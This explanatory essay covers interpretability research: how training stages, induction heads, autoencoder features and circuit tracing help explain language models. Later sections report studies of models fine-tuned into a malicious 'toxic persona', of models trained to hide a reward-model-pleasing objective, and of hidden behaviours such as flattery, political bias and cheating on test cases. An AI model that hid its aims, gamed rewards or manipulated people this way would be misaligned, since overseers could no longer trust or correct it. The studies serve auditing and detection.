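Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. A larger drop means the model gains more from the additional text. In the models they studied, this gap appeared in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

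Switching off an induction head in the finished model shows that the model uses it now. To test whether the heads caused the jump in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues built the mechanism's first step, the copying, into the attention calculation. This let one-layer networks form the mechanism, which they ordinarily can't. These networks developed in-context learning, and deeper networks developed it earlier than they had without the change.

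The data also affect what a network learns. In 2022 Chan and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences and found that in-context learning emerged only when items came in bursts and there were many rare classes. When the data were evenly spread, the networks stored the answers in their weights instead. This makes sense, because a rare name that appears several times in one document is easier to copy from earlier in the document than to memorise.

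In 2023 Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning can emerge and then disappear during training. In their artificial tasks, networks first learned to use the context and then, while the loss was still falling, switched to answers stored in their weights. In 2025 Yin and Steinhardt found that some induction heads in language models turn into another kind of head during training. These heads infer the task, such as translating into French, from a few examples in the prompt, and they eventually account for most of a model's ability to learn a task from examples.

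The same attention head may do different jobs at different times during training, so a description that is correct at one checkpoint may be wrong at a later one. A sudden jump in performance may also come from gradual changes inside the network. In a 2024 study of small networks, Singh and colleagues found that many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and that their combined effect produced a sudden improvement.

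### A formula for stages

Saphra's approach is mostly experimental. Developmental interpretability, a research programme that Jesse Hoogland and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from singular learning theory, which gives a mathematical account of why training might proceed in stages. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same function. Timaeus, a research organisation that Hoogland helped found, does much of the work in developmental interpretability.

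The theory concerns an idealised learner that doesn't settle on one set of weights, but gives each set a probability according to how well it fits the data. We can divide the possible weights into regions and ask which region gets the most probability. For a region whose best weights have an average loss of L, the answer depends on

F ≈ n·L + λ·ln n

where n is the number of training examples. The region with the lowest F wins. The number λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low. With one weight w and a loss of w², keeping the loss below 0.0001 means setting w to within 0.01 of the best value. With a loss of w⁴, anywhere within 0.1 will do. The coefficient is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second. Weights that can change freely without affecting the loss add nothing. The earlier network with two weights and a whole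 line of perfect fits therefore has a coefficient of ½, while a network that needed both weights set precisely would have 1.

The formula balances fit against complexity. Suppose one region contains a simple solution with a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, and another contains a complicated solution with a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 50.

| Training examples | F for the simple solution | F for the complicated solution | Preferred |
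|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 395 | Simple |
| 20,000 | 2,050 | 1,495 | Complicated |

The switch comes at about 8,100 examples. A hundred examples later, the complicated solution is about 85 times as probable as the simpler one. A learner could therefore change suddenly even though the data arrive steadily.

Gradient descent doesn't work like this ideal learner, and the formula counts examples, not training steps, so researchers have to test whether real training follows a similar pattern. They estimate the coefficient by sampling weights close to a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises. Hoogland and colleagues reported in 2025 that its value in small transformers changes at the same time as recognisable events in training, such as new structures forming.

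The same year, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient separately for each attention head in a two-layer language model. During training, the heads' curves moved apart, and heads of the same type ended up with similar curves. This led the researchers to heads, not previously described in this model, that memorise common combinations of words, including combinations with other words in between. These heads had higher coefficients than heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction heads. The researchers also estimated the coefficient on particular kinds of text. On computer code, disturbing the weights of the memorising heads in the first layer mattered much less than disturbing those of the induction heads. The method doesn't require knowing in advance what type of head to look for, but it takes a lot of computation, and researchers have so far demonstrated it only on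 toy models.

Barez and colleagues, including Saphra and Biderman, add that this evidence is largely retrospective. Researchers match changes in the coefficient to events they already know about, and nobody has yet used it to predict a change.

### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress in this research by three abilities. The easiest is predicting a property of a model from its training setup, ideally before training starts. Intervening is harder, because it requires noticing during a run that training is heading toward a bad result and correcting it. The hardest is designing a training procedure that reliably produces the properties developers want.

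Memorisation is one example of progress on prediction. Researchers on the Pythia models expected that models would be more likely to memorise text seen late in training, because they have less time to forget it. Their first experiments found that the order made no difference, but later studies with better methods found that it does. Predicting which passages a large model will memorise, without training the model, is still unsolved. Researchers have also made some progress on predicting abilities. In 2024 Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much earlier the ability appeared as they added fine-tuning data. From this they could forecast whether it would appear without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

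The syntax experiment is this kind of intervention, since the researchers changed when and whether an ability developed. But the model was small, and the researchers already knew what to look for. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has published a working system that monitors a large training run, detects a problem, corrects it and checks the result.

Biderman and colleagues also say that these abilities are only signs of understanding. A developer could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying thousands of them, and still not know why either worked. They argue that success without an explanation, though it would satisfy many developers, tends not to carry over to the next model, and that patches can leave the cause of a problem in place. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly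 added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing what the model had learned.

### Missing records and plausible stories

Most people can't study the training history of the models they use, which Saphra named in the interview as one of the biggest obstacles. Companies rarely give outsiders access to checkpoints, and multiple training runs of a large model are rarer still. Public families such as Pythia and OLMo partly make up for this, but they are smaller than the leading models and most have had much less reinforcement learning, so a history worked out on them may not apply to the leading models. Companies can study their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but outsiders then have to take the company's word for what it found.

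An explanation based on training history can be as much of a just-so story as one based on the finished weights. Someone who sees a structure and an ability appear together can easily invent a reason why one led to the other. Saphra accepts this and writes that causal claims need interventions. She gives an example from her own work, in which fine-tuned text classifiers fell into separate clusters that handled unfamiliar examples differently. The obvious explanation was that each run had become stuck in its own region of the loss, but one cluster might simply have contained slower runs that would later have joined the other. She and her colleagues compared several checkpoints and found that models at the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, while some others moved to the better cluster.

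Researchers can test explanations based on training history by copying and restarting training runs. In 2020 Frankle and colleagues saved networks at various points, then continued training each one several times with different random choices. Runs continued from a very early save could end up in separate regions of the loss landscape, while runs from a later save ended up in the same one. This shows roughly when chance stops having a large effect on the outcome. In 2019 Achille and colleagues showed that poor-quality data early in training can cause lasting damage that the same data does not cause later. These experiments require full control of the training run, and the compute they need grows quickly with model size.

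The history of a mechanism also doesn't reveal what it is doing on a particular input. We can know that induction heads formed after a few billion tokens, and that repetition in the data encouraged them, without knowing whether a model copied a name in a given answer or remembered it from training. Saphra agrees that some questions don't need a history. Even ancient people, she writes, could see the purpose of many organs: "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The last item is a joke about Aristotle, who thought that the brain cools the blood. Anatomists corrected him by examining brains, centuries before anyone knew how brains had evolved.

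## What do the finished weights explain that data and training do not?

A training recipe can usually produce several different programs, and the weights show which one a particular run produced. In the earlier network with two weights, w1 = 0.5 and w1 = 1.5 fit the training examples equally well. Once training is finished, we can read both weights and calculate the network's output for any input.

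Testing covers only the inputs that somebody thinks to try. The researchers who trained the bracket networks knew to try strings such as ")(", but nobody has a complete list of the inputs worth trying on a large model. A correct description of the model's algorithm would therefore be more useful than a long list of test results. It would also help people who have the weights but not the training data.

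### The character behind the insecure code

Single neurons in large models are often hard to interpret, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. These directions are called features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the list contains the features French (1, 0), code (0, 1) and sarcasm (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) can be described equally well as 1.2 times French plus 1.6 times code or as 2 times sarcasm. Training typically penalises the sum of the coefficients, which is 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty leads the autoencoder to represent the activations as sarcasm.

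In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this tool to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers on other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They asked the model the same 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and ranked the features by how much their activation had risen. They then added each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations as it wrote, and kept the ten that had the strongest effect in producing malicious answers.

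The most effective feature responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. The researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm. The researchers think GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Strengthening a malicious one lowers the loss during fine-tuning because it makes bad answers more likely, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

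The feature also gave an early warning. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, its activation had already risen substantially, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The threshold for a score above zero was between 25% and 75% bad examples, depending on the subject. The feature also became more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding problems and scored 0% on the same test.

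Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, could reproduce it, and could compare the model with its version from just before a short fine-tuning run. When they ranked the features by activation on the fine-tuning examples, without the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. They could have found these features without knowing what misbehaviour to look for, but they would still have needed the original model.

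The researchers also needed text to name the features, because an autoencoder only supplies a direction for each one. They worked out what each direction meant by collecting the web and chat passages that activated it most. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched the data for the origin of such features. They found similar features in four open models, and strengthening a single one produced up to 62% misaligned answers. When they traced the features to a million documents from an open pretraining collection, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and the wish to do harm. Researchers could thus use the weights to identify which feature the fine-tuning had strengthened, and the documents gave them a possible explanation for why the model had it.

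### Tracing a single answer

Features can also help explain a single answer a model gives. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it was then selling. The researchers built a substitute model whose more readable components imitate part of the original's calculation. For a given prompt, they computed how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word, and discarded the small contributions. They checked the result by changing features in the original model.

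When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the traced circuit, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the trace also showed a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin. Its training data probably contain many pages that mention Dallas and Austin together, and others that give the capital of Texas, but reading them wouldn't show which connection the model used for this answer.

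The researchers said that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose these short prompts themselves, so the figure may be lower for ordinary use. Even the successful traces explain only what information moves between words, not why the attention heads attend to those words, and the substitute model doesn't reproduce the original exactly.

Researchers have since built more tools for reading activations. The logit lens, from 2020, feeds a middle layer's activations into the output layer to see which words it would predict from them. It works badly in early layers, because a model represents things differently there. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for these differences between layers. Another recent tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about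 another model's activations.

By November 2026 researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights, but they were still far from a complete account of any such model. Barez and colleagues write that methods for explaining models have lagged behind what the models can do. They think it unclear whether current methods are enough to deal with failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a model deliberately hiding its aims.

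### Looking for a hidden objective

A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic comes closest to a direct comparison of weights, data and conversation. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in its training would score highly, including odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. They then trained it not to admit this. Four teams that knew nothing about the objective had to find out what was wrong with the model.

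Three teams had both the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model through an interface, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model in unusual ways and looked at features from a sparse autoencoder.

This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because every team had either both the weights and the data or neither. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result. The experiment is hard to repeat with people, because anyone who already knows the secret can't take part.

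Later studies replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or a habit of flattering Anthropic's researchers. It combined two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right.

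| Agent's tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success across all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the first words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. They made no real difference on another group, and slightly reduced the agent's success on the models with the stronger training against confession. In one easy case, a model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But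 supplying the first words of many answers worked in 15 of 16 runs.

The three best tools work without looking at any weights or activations, but they require more control over the model than a chat window usually allows. They also work partly by bringing out traces of the training data. When asked to write the user's side of a conversation, the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, like the users in its training examples. Having the model continue plain text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. None of the agents had the training data, so the benchmark doesn't show how much it would have helped.

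The agents often had more trouble using a clue than finding it. For a model that cheats by writing code to fit only the test cases, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming-competition problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to narrow this gap. The internal tools' low scores therefore reflect the agents' skill as well as what the tools can reveal.

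### Several correct readings

Even a skilled reader may find more than one algorithm in the same weights. For example, a network that computes XOR should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. One such network has two hidden neurons, and its output is 3 times the first neuron's value minus 4 times the second's.

| Inputs | First neuron: a + b | Second neuron: a + b − 0.5, or 0 if negative | Output |
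|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

With thresholds of 0.5 and 1, the first neuron can be read as detecting "at least one" and the second as detecting "both", so the output is "at least one but not both". With thresholds of 1.5 and 0.25, the first can be read as detecting "both" and the second "at least one", which also gives the right output every time.

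We can test these two readings by giving the network two 1s but setting the second neuron to 0, the value it has when both inputs are 0. On the first reading, this switches off "both", so the output should go up. On the second, it switches off "at least one", so the output should stay at 0. The network outputs 6, which supports the first reading.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether such tests always leave only one interpretation. They trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, so that it was small enough to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations in which every neuron matched some logical operation, over 45,000 in all. They then tested just two candidate algorithms by changing activations,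 as in the experiment above. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. None of the trained networks had exactly one reading. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because less of the network was left unused. This is a reason to hope that large models, which do many tasks, are less ambiguous than tiny ones. But when the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

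Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms and make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept any explanation that lets them do so. For people who want to know which algorithm the network uses, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation.

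Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition comes closer to this stricter standard than most, because they also tested what happened when they removed the parts of the network's computation that the explanation left out. Few explanations of larger networks cover as much.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

Large models rarely represent an idea in one neuron, so researchers first look for a mapping that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. They then test whether the network follows a proposed algorithm by swapping values between sentences. For example, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. If the mapping has found where the network stores the giver's position, copying that value from a sentence where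 the giver is named first should change the answer to "Kristi". The score is the share of swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

The standard method allows only rotations, which turn the coordinates without bending them. Some evidence suggests that networks don't always store information in a form that rotations can isolate, which is a reason to allow more flexible mappings. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm, that the activations in each layer still identify the input exactly, and that for every possible answer, some setting of each layer's activations produces it.

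If the activations identify the input, an extreme mapping can work like a huge table. It looks up the input, finds the intermediate value the algorithm would compute, and after a swap supplies activations that lead to the required answer. The mapping itself then carries out the algorithm, so a perfect score doesn't show how the network normally gets its answers.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm for Juana and Kristi matched Pythia models perfectly before any training, when their weights were still random. A rotation couldn't produce a perfect match at that stage. In a model with 410 million weights, the rotation's score rose during training about as fast as the model's ability to do the task.

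The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a version of this problem. They argued that, on a loose definition of computation, almost any physical object carries out any computation, because one can always match its states to the program's steps. Searle said that, on this definition, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

One reply is to allow only simple mappings. Sutter and colleagues thought this reasonable when there is independent evidence that the network stores the information in a simple form, but they had no general argument for how simple a mapping must be. Another is to test the mapping on new inputs. When they fitted a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the score fell sharply.

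*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical response to the proof, accepts that a complicated mapping shows, in a minimal sense, that a network implements an algorithm, because someone can use the mapping to control the output. But people almost never want to explain a fixed list of past answers. They want to know what the system will do next, so a good explanation has to predict that. For example, suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the answers to those questions are the same. If we explain this by saying the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to manage with arrows in place of faces. A mapping that only looks up old cases gives us no reason to expect this. There is some evidence that simple mappings do help with prediction. Huang and colleagues found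 that variables located by rotation helped to predict whether a model would get altered versions of a task right, such as prices in a different currency.

### A false match with a simple mapping

Simple mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but isn't connected to anything later in the network. In this version with invented numbers, another value in the same layer controls the verb, which is plural if that value is above 0.

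| Sentence | Gender neuron | Verb value | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | −1 | is |
| The first sentence after the swap | 0 | 1 | are |

Suppose someone tests the false claim that the model uses plural verbs for women. They pick a diagonal direction that combines the two numbers, so they swap the pair's average, which is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. To give the man's sentence the woman's average without changing anything else, they add 2 to both numbers. This raises the verb value to 1, and the model writes "are", as it would if the claim were true. But all the information about gender came from a neuron that the model never uses.

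Real models have some directions that separate inputs and others that affect the output, even without deliberately added disconnected neurons. Sutter and colleagues found such false matches in pretrained models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using mappings only slightly more general than rotations.

Testing on new inputs wouldn't necessarily catch the mistake, since the swap in the example would work equally well with "the king" and "the queen". The easiest check is to run the model without the swap. Contrary to the claim, it writes "is" after both sentences. This check works only because the claim is wrong about ordinary sentences. A false account of how a model adds could still predict the right sums, and then the researcher would have to find out whether the two directions are connected when the model runs normally.

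### Same behaviour, different readability

The tools that look for features or hidden behaviours have another weakness, even for people who have the weights and ask a sensible question. In July 2026, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested in *The Model Organism Lottery* whether these tools work equally well on models that behave alike. They used two small open models, with about a billion weights each, to train 61 "model organisms", which are models deliberately given an odd behaviour so that researchers can study it. Each was trained to state false facts about baking cakes, favour Italian food, or bring up submarines when discussing the military.

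For each behaviour they used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until the models showed the behaviour about equally often. The methods included training on example conversations, on documents describing the behaviour, and on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In one version they built the behaviour into the data for one stage of the developer's own post-training, which is closer to how a real model might pick up a habit by accident. They then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

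The tools' success varied widely between models with the same behaviour, and no training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read. Models that learned the behaviour as part of the developer's own post-training were usually among the hardest. When only the source of the training data differed, submarine models trained on newly generated examples were harder to read than those trained on existing text. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, though the researchers could test this for only one of the three behaviours.

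The behaviour was hardest to identify in models that had learned it from another model's answers. The researchers trained 96 such students, each on answers from a teacher built on the other small model, so that hidden signals like those that passed on the love of owls were unlikely to carry over. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in their students. For students whose teachers had learned from pairs of answers, the figure was 5.6%. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data are written in an unusual style that leaves a mark on the weights, while a student's training data show the behaviour only in another model's normal style.

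The strongest results also came from comparing a model with the earlier version it was trained from, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Someone who downloads a large commercial model often doesn't have that earlier version.

These were small models with harmless habits, and better tools may close some of the gaps. But they show that two sets of weights can behave the same way while one is much harder to read because of how it was trained. The weights and architecture together still determine everything the model does, but a person reading the weights may miss some of it. If an activation oracle finds nothing odd in a downloaded model, the model may have no hidden habit, or it may have picked one up from another model's answers. Without the training records, the auditor can't judge which is more likely.
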